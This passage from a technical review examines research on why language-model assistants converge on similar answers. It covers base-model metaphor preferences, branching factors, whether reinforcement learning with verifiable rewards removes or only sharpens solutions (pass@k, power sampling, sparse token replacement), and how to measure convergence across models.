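With ordinary fine-tuning, the food examples also apparently weakened the model's preference for its favourite metaphors, an effect the researchers do not emphasise. Adding a single metaphor comparing nostalgia to a cupcake, along with the four for the other topics, reduced the share of photographs from 79% to 32%, although the model never used the cupcake. A few unusual examples therefore weakened the convergence, even though Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse SFT data might not directly solve the problem of uniform content. The effect was much smaller for doubt and hope, where the favourite's share fell by only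 four points.

### Making a base model answer like an assistant

If the preferences were already in the base model, the right prompt should bring them out without any training. Fortier and colleagues tested three base models with the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the equivalent for the other four topics. The completions were varied. Llama's, for example, compared time to a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text. The table shows the most common image each model produced with this addition, and how many of 100 outputs used it.

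| | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Four words were enough to make Llama's metaphors for time nearly uniform. The effect was weaker on the other topics, and one image accounted for more than half of the outputs in only 5 of the 15 cases. Some of the variety without the four words was disorder, because many completions didn't follow the expected form and the program that extracted the images sometimes failed to identify them.

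A third prompt gave the base models three well-known metaphors about other topics as examples, such as love as a battlefield. This also made the outputs more uniform. In a follow-up experiment, uniformity depended heavily on the choice of examples. With a different set of well-known metaphors, 82% of the outputs compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. With less conventional examples, which compared things to a library, a garden and a kettle, 27% of the outputs used a river and 2% a thief. The remaining 71% used 26 other images.

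The conventional and unconventional examples both showed the model what a metaphor should look like, so a clear format alone does not cause the collapse. The examples also indicated what kind of writer had produced them. This supports the mixture explanation and counts against the idea that the base model is uniform, since it can imitate both a writer who uses clichés and one who avoids them.

Another possible explanation for the effect of the four-word opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", is that it strongly cues the base model to imitate conversations with earlier assistants in its pretraining text. The uniformity would then be present in the new base model but would come from the post-training of older models. Fortier and colleagues raise a version of this possibility for Qwen3, which needed less guidance to converge and may have seen more assistant-style text. Repeating the experiment on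 a base model trained only on text written before chatbots became common would help test this explanation.

### Fewer possible continuations

Metaphors are a small sample of what models write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing across several kinds of task by estimating how many continuations a model has to choose from at each step. They call this the branching factor:

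B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole text and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 2 over 10 tokens means the model's output is as varied as a random pick from 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely texts.

The branching factor of the Llama base models was usually two to five times that of their assistants. The difference was greatest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could be 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the assistant. If these averages held for the first five tokens, the base model would effectively have about 250,000 possible openings and the assistant about 2.5. Many of the 250,000 could express the same idea in different words.

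Both kinds of model also narrowed as their answers got longer. This happened even when the prompt was a string of random characters, which gives no information about a writer, so the narrowing is probably not just the result of the base model inferring who is writing. Yang and colleagues attribute it to a general tendency of models to become more predictable as they continue their own text. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then fell again.

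Yang and colleagues tested whether the base model already contains narrow continuations. They had Llama 3 70B, a base model, write answers, and a much smaller assistant supplied one word whenever the base model gave its top token a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then fell. Yang and colleagues propose that post-training mainly steers a model towards a few stylistic words, such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model had already learned.

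This agrees with the effect of "Sure! Happy to help." on metaphors. However, the method may have produced part of the fall, because the assistant took over where the base model was least certain and left the base model the choices that were already easy. The experiment shows that a few words can lead a base model into narrow continuations, but not that the finished assistant gives the same answers for the same reason.

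### Do the favourites survive post-training?

If post-training only revealed a preference, the prompted base model and the trained assistant should have the same top answers. Fortier and colleagues' results for Llama are mixed. The base model with the four-word opening and the fine-tuned model had the same top answers for time (rivers) and doubt (shadows). After fine-tuning, the top answer changed from a time machine to a photograph for nostalgia, from a bridge to a map for language, and from a light to a compass for hope. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small added set of weights, the top answer for hope was a seed.

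The base model may contain several possible favourites, with the prompt or the training data determining which one appears. This is more plausible than a single hidden preference. It also gives post-training a larger role, because a base model with 20 possible favourites doesn't determine which one an assistant will repeat.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) looked for the same pattern in simpler tasks, where they could list every valid answer. They used 15 tasks, such as choosing a random digit or rolling a die, and gave each model 100 openings in very different styles. One was "According to my calculations, the number is", and another imitated a pirate. For every opening, they collected 2,000 valid answers from each stage of Olmo 2 and Tulu 3.

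The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening: one might lead to a strong preference for 7 and another to a preference for 1. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and the distribution of answers closely matched the base model's distribution for one of the 100 openings. Samanta and colleagues call this base-model distribution the seed distribution. In later training stages, probability concentrated further on the seed's most common answers.

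This fits the mixture explanation well, because the base model behaved like many different speakers and the assistant like one. But the researchers identified the seed after SFT by searching 100 candidates for the closest match, and with that many a fairly close match could arise by chance. Predicting the seed before SFT would be a stronger test, which they leave to future work. They could not identify a seed among the 100 openings for colours or metaphors about time, so the result is best established for short lists of numbers.

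*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides separate evidence that does not depend on finding the right opening. For each of 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", Parikh took about six answers common among current assistants and compared the probabilities that open models gave them. The base models already ranked the assistants' most common answer first for 56% to 68% of the questions, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share was 68% both before and after SFT.

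Post-training left the ranking of answers largely unchanged but concentrated more probability on the top one. After SFT, the same Olmo model gave its leading candidate 58% of the six answers' combined probability, up from 44%. The entropy of its sampled answers fell from 3.19 to 1.35 bits, or from about 9 effective answers to 2.5. Some of the base model's extra answers may have been off-topic, because Parikh sampled it by letting it continue raw text. Even so, the base model often named trees other than its most likely one, and much of that variety disappeared after SFT.

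Parikh also found a very rare answer that SFT seems to have made much more likely. Asked to pick a word, the Olmo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. After SFT, it chose that word 27 times out of 198, more often than any other. The base probability was probably below 1.5%, so SFT probably raised it about ninefold or more. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples, and Parikh does not claim that those examples caused the change. DPO and reinforcement learning later reduced its share to 7% and then 2%, so the later stages can also make a favourite answer less common.

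### Larger models and narrower data

The effect of model size is difficult to explain if assistants reveal a uniformity that already existed in the base model. Springer and colleagues found that larger base models write more varied stories, while larger assistants generally write less varied ones. The mixture explanation can account for the base-model trend if larger models learn to imitate more writers, but it needs a further assumption to account for the assistant trend, for instance that larger models settle more firmly on a single writer.

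Springer and colleagues attribute the collapse to narrow training data instead. In their experiments, models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding SFT examples reduced variety further. If SFT only had to establish who was speaking, a thousand examples might be enough, and further examples should have little effect. Larger models fit the data more closely, which would also explain why larger assistants are less varied. Skobelev and colleagues likewise conclude that SFT isn't inherently biased towards collapse, and that whether it increases or reduces diversity depends on the model and the data.

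The two explanations are compatible. Fine-tuning on narrow SFT data can teach the model that the speaker is a conventional assistant and also teach that assistant a few stock answers. The metaphor experiments support the first effect more strongly than they count against the second, because they cover only five topics and fine-tune one moderately sized model on a very small dataset.

### Which variety counts as lost?

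Under the mixture explanation, the base model's variety comes from differences between writers and from variation within each writer's answers. An assistant that always speaks as the same character loses the first kind almost by definition. Researchers count this as part of the loss when they compare the assistant with a base model that has no information about the writer. They could estimate more fairly how much the variation within a single writer's answers changed by giving the base model an opening that identifies one competent author.

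The choice of author would affect the result. Llama's metaphors for time were nearly uniform after conventional examples and quite varied after unconventional ones, so an assistant could look slightly or severely collapsed depending on which set it was compared with. A careful test would use many authors and report the range of results.

The differences between writers matter. A simulated survey needs them because a population is a mixture of people. A novelist looking for ideas may also prefer one suggestion from each of 20 imaginary writers to 20 from the same writer.

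These differences may still be within reach. If the model can still imitate the other writers, asking the assistant to write as someone else should restore the differences, but earlier results suggest that this works only partly. In Wu and colleagues' book reviews, giving Llama 2 Chat a persona closed only part of the gap. Removing the chat template increased variety more reliably in Yun and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the template itself identifies the speaker. Samanta and colleagues' 100 openings had almost no effect after SFT, although they only set the style of the reply and did not ask the model to write as a different person.

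There is also some evidence that post-training makes the chosen writer less varied. In the random-number tasks, the distributions moved slightly away from the seed after DPO and reinforcement learning, which Samanta and colleagues interpret as further sharpening. If they are right, the finished assistants were less varied than the single base-model writer they most resembled, and the loss of the mixture of writers explains only part of the drop in diversity.

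## Does reinforcement learning remove solutions or only make them rarer?

Nobody can say for certain which stories or metaphors a model could still produce. Mathematics and programming problems are easier to study because a program can check each answer. If even one attempt in 10,000 is a genuine solution, the model can reach it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models with the same kind of check. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR gives a model new solutions or only makes existing ones more common, and whether it removes some of the solutions the model had.

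### Reading a pass@k curve

Researchers usually plot pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A on 20% of its attempts and problem B on 1%. After RLVR, it solves A on 90% of its attempts and B on 0.01%. The last column of the table describes another trained model, which also solves A on 90% of its attempts but can never solve B.

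| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained, B rarer | Trained, B gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 50.0% |

Both trained models are far ahead on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes them at 11 attempts. As the number of attempts grows, the average depends less on how reliably a model solves its easier problems and more on how many problems it can solve at all.

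A crossing shows that training lowered the success rate on at least one problem. If the rate had risen or stayed the same on every problem, the trained model's curve could not fall below the base model's. But it doesn't show that training removed any solutions. At 256 attempts, the two trained models differ by only 1.3 points, too little for a real test to detect. Telling them apart takes tens of thousands of attempts, but most studies stop at a few hundred.

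### How the dispute began

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew these curves for a range of models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they applied RLVR directly to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

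Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They also conclude that it adds no new ways of reasoning, because the trained models' solutions were already reasonably probable under the base models. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range.

Lucky guesses could distort these results. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A model whose wrong answers are more varied tries more distinct answers, so guessing alone could help a base model overtake its trained version.

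To check whether the models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the successes they checked, although the AIME sample is tiny.

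Programming avoids the problem because a program can hardly pass all its unit tests by luck, and the reported pattern there is the same. However, the starting models in those experiments had already been instruction-tuned, so the results don't show what a base model could do.

### Were the newly solved problems really new?

If RLVR only makes existing solutions more common, the base model should be able to solve the problems that the trained model newly gets right. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

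This is clear evidence of sharpening, but the problems were easy. The base model had failed them under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. With random sampling, it solved them on 24% of single attempts and 78% of the time within eight attempts. The experiment covers only problems that RLVR fixed, so it can't show whether other solutions became rarer.

In a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain came from better formatting. A short RLVR run raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. When they continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short run may therefore mainly make correct answers easier for the checker to recognise, while a longer one can also improve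 the reasoning. A base model may also score lower on a pass@k test because it formats correct answers badly.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that training a Qwen3-14B model raised its pass@1 on 30 mathematics problems by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 solved problems to 19. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has only a 47% chance of solving it within 64 attempts, so a difference of one problem could easily be chance. The starting model also had a "thinking mode" for long reasoning, which suggests that it had already been post-trained.

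Verma calls the result decisive for his setup but not a universal rule. It is better evidence about whether training adds solutions than about whether it removes them, because the trained model solved none of the 10 problems that the starting model failed. But failure in 64 attempts can't show that either model lacked a solution.

### Reaching problems that the starting model never solved

RLVR has difficulty with problems that a model almost never solves. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws a group of answers to each problem and computes an advantage for each answer:

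advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the problem doesn't affect the reward part of the update.

A problem with a 1% success rate gives no training signal in 92% of groups of eight samples. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the shared weights, which can make the rare solution even rarer.

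Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply the missing signal. They gave the model up to 256 attempts at each training problem and selected 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to these 20, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

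Across five starting models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 evaluation problems within 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350 because 38 problems that the starting models had solved became unsolved. Some of the gains and losses could be chance.

RLVR alone did not produce the gain, since the model also learned from a teacher's solutions. Those sixty examples could have taught the model a new way of working, though they can't contain the answers to 226 other problems. Cai and colleagues therefore agree with Yue and colleagues more than their title suggests, since both groups found that a teacher's solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

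Ordinary RLVR changes scores little on average, but the individual results vary widely. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, pass@256 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 for Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7%. Some starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained for long reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. A tight limit on output length might have cut off many answers. In that case, training could have raised the score by making the model finish sooner, without making any new solutions available.

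Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) report expansion without a teacher in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RLVR to checkpoints saved along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they ran SFT first, pass@32 rose after SFT and then fell slightly after RLVR. They conclude that sharpening occurs only when RLVR follows SFT.

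This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found crossings in mathematics models that had no separate SFT stage. The conclusion also depends on the starting point. After about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, both routes ended with similar pass@32 scores. RLVR looks like expansion when the comparison starts from a weak base model, and like sharpening when it starts from an SFT model that can already solve those problems.

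Thirty-two attempts are also too few to show that a solution is new. If training raises a problem's success rate from 1% to 10%, its pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, even though the base model could already solve it. Bansal and colleagues also gave the base model eight worked examples and the trained models none, and left out runs on early checkpoints that failed to improve. On the harder MATH problems, RLVR was less effective until the researchers added more mathematics to the pretraining data.

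ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent case for the view that longer training can expand the range of solutions a model can reach. According to Verma, it uses more training steps, a wide range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. Under the ideal formula for training with a KL penalty, one round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. After a reset, the next round can multiply it by the same factor again. A solution that was a million times rarer than a typical wrong answer could therefore become common after several rounds, as long as its initial probability was above zero.

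In this idealised case, sharpening and expansion are the same process. Whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the researchers allow the base model. Verma cancelled a planned long run because of his 30-problem result, so his work does not test ProRL. Du and colleagues found a gain after 2,000 more steps, which gives some support to the idea that longer training does more than sharpen.

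### Can sharpening alone reproduce the gain?

If RLVR only sharpens, it should be possible to get the same benefit by sharpening the base model's distribution directly. This is the idea behind power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling*. The target is the base model's probability for each whole answer, raised to a power α and rescaled. Their algorithm approaches the target by repeatedly revising a draft:

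1. It picks a random position in the draft and has a model rewrite everything after it.
2. It compares the probabilities of the old and new versions under the base model.
3. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on this comparison, and otherwise returns to the old one.

If the base model itself writes the revisions at a temperature of 1, the probability of keeping a new version is

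min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^(α − 1))

With α at 4, the algorithm always keeps a revision that is more probable than the old version, and has a one-in-eight chance of keeping one that is half as probable. Karan and Du report that the algorithm nearly matched or exceeded RLVR on several benchmarks, with much better pass@k at large k. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which makes the method more than ten times faster, presents such results as strong support for the view that the reasoning abilities seen after RLVR are largely latent in the base model.

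Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on harder problems. (They are a different group from the one that proposed Verbalized Sampling.) They used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by RLVR, using GRPO and no SFT. Before training, they removed copies of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

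Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the RLVR gain on MATH-500 across three pairs of models, but it brought no consistent benefit on AIME. The table shows pass@1 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| After RLVR | 23.1% | 22.9% |

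Power sampling also did not widen the range of problems solved. With eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it solved 400 of the 500, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

The limit on output length may explain part of the failure on AIME. All methods had to finish within 8,192 tokens, and power sampling raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%. A longer limit might have let some of them finish, though not the 13% that ended in repetition.

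An inaccurate sampler is unlikely to be the only cause. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss fine-tuned a base model to match the sharpened distribution directly. The fine-tuned model came much closer to the target than existing samplers do, but the gains were still inconsistent and limited to certain models and tasks. RLVR therefore seems to do something on hard problems that uniform sharpening does not, so flattening an RLVR-trained model's distribution with a single exponent would probably not restore the base model.

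### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the choices that produce the gain. They ran both models on the same text and compared each model's most probable next token. Where the tokens differed, they used the RLVR model's token. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model.

The RLVR model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet pass@1 rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval, 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, this sparse replacement recovered 87% to 107% of the gain across the three pairs. A small share of tokens can change a whole answer because the base model continues from each replaced token. The average length rose from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RLVR model's 6,504.

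On AIME, all of these answers began with "Alright", the RLVR model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised pass@1 to 13.2%, which achieved 35% of the gain. This resembles the effect of "Sure! Happy to help." on base models' metaphors.

The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Most were ordinary changes of wording, but some replaced "So" with "Wait" and led the model to check the previous step. An attempt to imitate this by making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7%. The gain therefore depended on choosing the right word for the context, and none of the simple rules tested reproduced it.

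For larger numbers of attempts, they drew 512 answers per problem from each model and 256 with sparse replacement.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Sparse replacement | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the RLVR model at 256 attempts, where the difference between them is less than a third of one problem. Both models are still solving more problems as attempts increase, so the unsolved problems may only need more attempts. The RLVR model's average answer is also close to the length limit, which suggests that many attempts were cut off and that a longer limit could change the point at which the base model catches up.

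The three methods also use different amounts of compute per attempt. The base model's answers are half as long as the RLVR model's, so it can make about 256 attempts with the compute the RLVR model uses for 128. With equal compute, the base model leads 61.6% to 57.1%. Sparse replacement uses the most compute per attempt because both models have to process every token.

At 256 attempts, sparse replacement beats the RLVR model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model is similar, but the interval for that lead just includes zero. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer did not have the same effect. Such a mixture, with nearly the same pass@1, solved only 61.5% of the problems within 256 attempts.

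Sparse replacement also kept much of the base model's variety. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, the RLVR model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. So most of the gain in accuracy doesn't require losing as much variety as the RLVR model did. But the experiment can't show that the RLVR model kept the base model's solutions, because the base model wrote 96% of the combination's text. Zhang and colleagues also say the experiment doesn't establish that RLVR created solutions the base model lacked.

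The RLVR model's pass@256 was no higher at temperature 0.4 or 0.8 than at 0.6. All these tests used top-p sampling at 0.95, so this cutoff alone may be keeping some seemingly lost solutions out of reach.

### What carries over to open-ended answers

The arithmetic of pass@k applies to any kind of answer, so a story idea's absence from 256 samples doesn't show that the model has lost it. A few early words may also account for much of the narrowing in stories, as they do for much of the change in mathematical answers. Someone could test this by combining a base model and an assistant in the same way and measuring how varied the good stories are.

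But pass@k does not measure diversity, because it counts a problem as solved whether the model has one way to solve it or several. Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra on 10% of its attempts and by geometry on another 10%. After training, it uses algebra 90% of the time and can no longer use geometry. Its pass@k is higher at every k, although it has lost a method. Higher pass@k after training is therefore compatible with the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3. To detect the lost method, researchers would have to sort the correct solutions by approach and compute a separate pass@k curve for each approach.

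Stories and opinions have no program to check them, and a judge model is a poor substitute when the number of attempts is large. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, a model that produces only bad answers has a 92% chance of at least one false success in 256 attempts, so a single success is weak evidence that the model can produce a good answer. Pass@k also doesn't measure how often each answer appears, which matters in a simulated survey.

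RLVR usually rewards all correct answers equally, while preference training can favour the more familiar of two good stories. Evidence that RLVR leaves rare solutions within reach therefore doesn't show that preference training does the same for rare stories.

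## How should one test whether different models converge?

Models converge when they give similar answers to the same open question. How similar two models look can depend on how many answers are sampled from each, just as the leader on a pass@k curve can depend on k, because the models may share their most common answer but differ in their less common ones, or the reverse. Most of the published evidence comes from direct requests at a single sampling setting, so it shows much more about the most common answers than about the alternatives.

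### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, including requests for jokes, essays, business ideas and personal advice. They named the collection Infinity-Chat and used 100 of the requests for their main tests. Three people judged whether each of the 100 allowed several good answers, and for 89 of them, a majority said it did.

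The researchers drew 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. They computed the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For the 25 models in the main results, the average similarity among a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of model-request pairs. Across all the models, the share was about 70%.

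Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The average for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average.

They varied the setup in two ways, but neither tested how different the models' answers could become. First, they repeated the within-model test with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2.0, and they report that 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They reported average similarity between different models only for the original sampling settings. Second, they tested 42 models on reworded versions of 30 requests. Average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings, but the new wordings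 kept the original meaning and did not ask for more variety.

### How similar is too similar?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched comparison. It isn't matched because any two sensible metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe.

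*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a better baseline. (Schaeffer and co-author Kazdan also wrote the critique of min-p.) Using answers from 43 of the original models, the researchers measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering method did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so a score above 0.8 is not enough to conclude that two answers express the same idea.

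Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains, because the 61% in the min-p test is two to three times their own figures. But these figures may not be comparable, because the 61% could be a share of requests rather than of answer pairs. Jiang and colleagues call it a share of answer pairs, but they also say the min-p test used the same setup as their main within-model test, which counted requests by the average similarity of their answers.

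Counting the ideas gives clearer evidence. Among 2,150 metaphors about time from the 43 models, 90% compared time to a river. In a newer set of 750 from 15 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, 81% did. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3% of the older set and 14% of the newer one. The models therefore do share a strong favourite, but their answers don't form two main groups. Time is also an extreme case, because it produced less variety within each model than any of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

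The newer set contained 36 other images, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Most such answers came from five of the 15 models. Schaeffer and colleagues take the rare images as a sign that a better prompt could bring out more variety. That is plausible for the five models, but the other ten may have different or fewer alternatives.

### Creative tests with people for comparison

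Neither study has a human baseline. People also often compare time to a river, so models that favour rivers might be reflecting human writing accurately.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people by giving three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. They used seven models from different developers for the main comparison. In the alternative uses test, participants list creative uses for an object such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. In the divergent association task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The table shows the average embedding distance between the responses of two different people or two different models.

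| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Forward flow | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Divergent association | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models' responses were more alike than people's on every test, although individual models scored about as well as individual people on originality. The form of the answers may explain part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the alternative uses test, the distance between responses was 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models, a gap about half the original size. They still regard the effect of form as small.

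They also varied the system prompt. The strongest version told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. It raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, closing 42% of the gap with people. But a prompt that told the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the increase may come from any change to the usual prompt. These results cover only a few system prompts on one test, so they cannot show how far apart the models could get.

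### When favourites and alternatives disagree

Two imaginary pairs of models show how much the choice of measure matters. In the river pair, both models answer "river" 95% of the time. Each splits the remaining 5% equally among nine other images that the other model never gives. In the ten-image pair, both models can give the same ten images but have different favourites. Each gives its favourite 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time.

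To find how much probability two models share, take the smaller of their two probabilities for each image and add up the results:

shared probability = Σ min(p(y), q(y))

For the river pair, only the river counts, so the total is 95%. For the ten-image pair, the smaller probability is 1% for every image, so the total is 10%.

| | River pair | Ten-image pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one answer from each model matches | 90% | 2% |
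| Shared probability | 95% | 10% |
| Images that both models can give | 1 of 19 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared images expected after 50 answers each | 1 of 5.4 | 2.0 of 7.1 |
| Shared images expected after 500 answers each | 1 of 17.9 | 9.9 of 10 |

A study of default answers would show that the river pair had converged and the ten-image pair had not, while a study of every answer within reach would show the opposite. Jiang and colleagues used 50 answers per model in their test. With that many, the sets of images from the two pairs look fairly similar, and the difference becomes obvious only with several hundred answers per model.

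An average embedding distance would also miss the difference in reach, because nearly all the comparisons for the river pair are between rivers.

### What a choice of models adds

Liu and colleagues compared how much good variety each of 18 open models produced when asked to list every valid answer. They collected 50 answers per question and scored them by diversity coverage, their quality-weighted measure of variety. A model was dominant on a question if its score was at least 5% higher than any other model's. No model was dominant on 30% of real user requests, and more than five models were each dominant on at least 5% of them.

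They then trained a router, a small classifier that predicts from a request which model will have the highest coverage. The table gives average coverage in percent. For each set of questions, it shows the score of the best router version, which was different for the two sets.

| | Real user requests | Hand-picked questions | Questions with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each question | 18.1 | 37.5 | 92.7 |
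| Best single model for that set | 23.8 | 47.0 | 96.9 |
| Single model chosen from the router's training data | 23.8 | 38.6 | not tested |
| Router | 26.3 | 40.7 | not tested |
| Best model for each question | 33.0 | 59.6 | 97.9 |

The router was trained on user requests. On other user requests, it achieved about a quarter of the gain that a perfect choice would bring, but it did worse than Qwen3-14B alone on the hand-picked questions.

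The scores for a perfect choice probably exaggerate the differences between models, because the best of 18 results is likely to be partly luck. Suppose 18 models were equally good and their scores on each question varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score on each question would then average about 9 points above the models' true level. The router's gain is better evidence of real differences, because the router chose models for new requests without seeing their answers. Its gain shows that some models do predictably better on some requests.

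We can't tell from coverage alone whether two models can reach the same answers. One may score higher because it repeats itself less or writes better versions of the same ideas. Two models with equal coverage could each find 20 good answers and have all or none of them in common.

For questions with fixed answers, the scores set a minimum on the overlap. If one model finds a fraction a of the valid answers and another finds a fraction b, the fraction found by both must be at least a + b − 1. A randomly chosen model found 92.7% on average, so two such models must have at least 85% of the valid answers in common on average. On simple facts, the models have therefore largely converged in which answers they can produce. This is expected, since they all know facts such as which countries are in North America. On open-ended questions, Liu and colleagues' scores set no such minimum. To measure the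 overlap, they would have to match each model's answers against the others'.

### Similarity after elicitation

A few studies have looked at how similar models are after trying to increase variety, but none of those described here compares the sets of valid answers that each model can reach with its best prompt.

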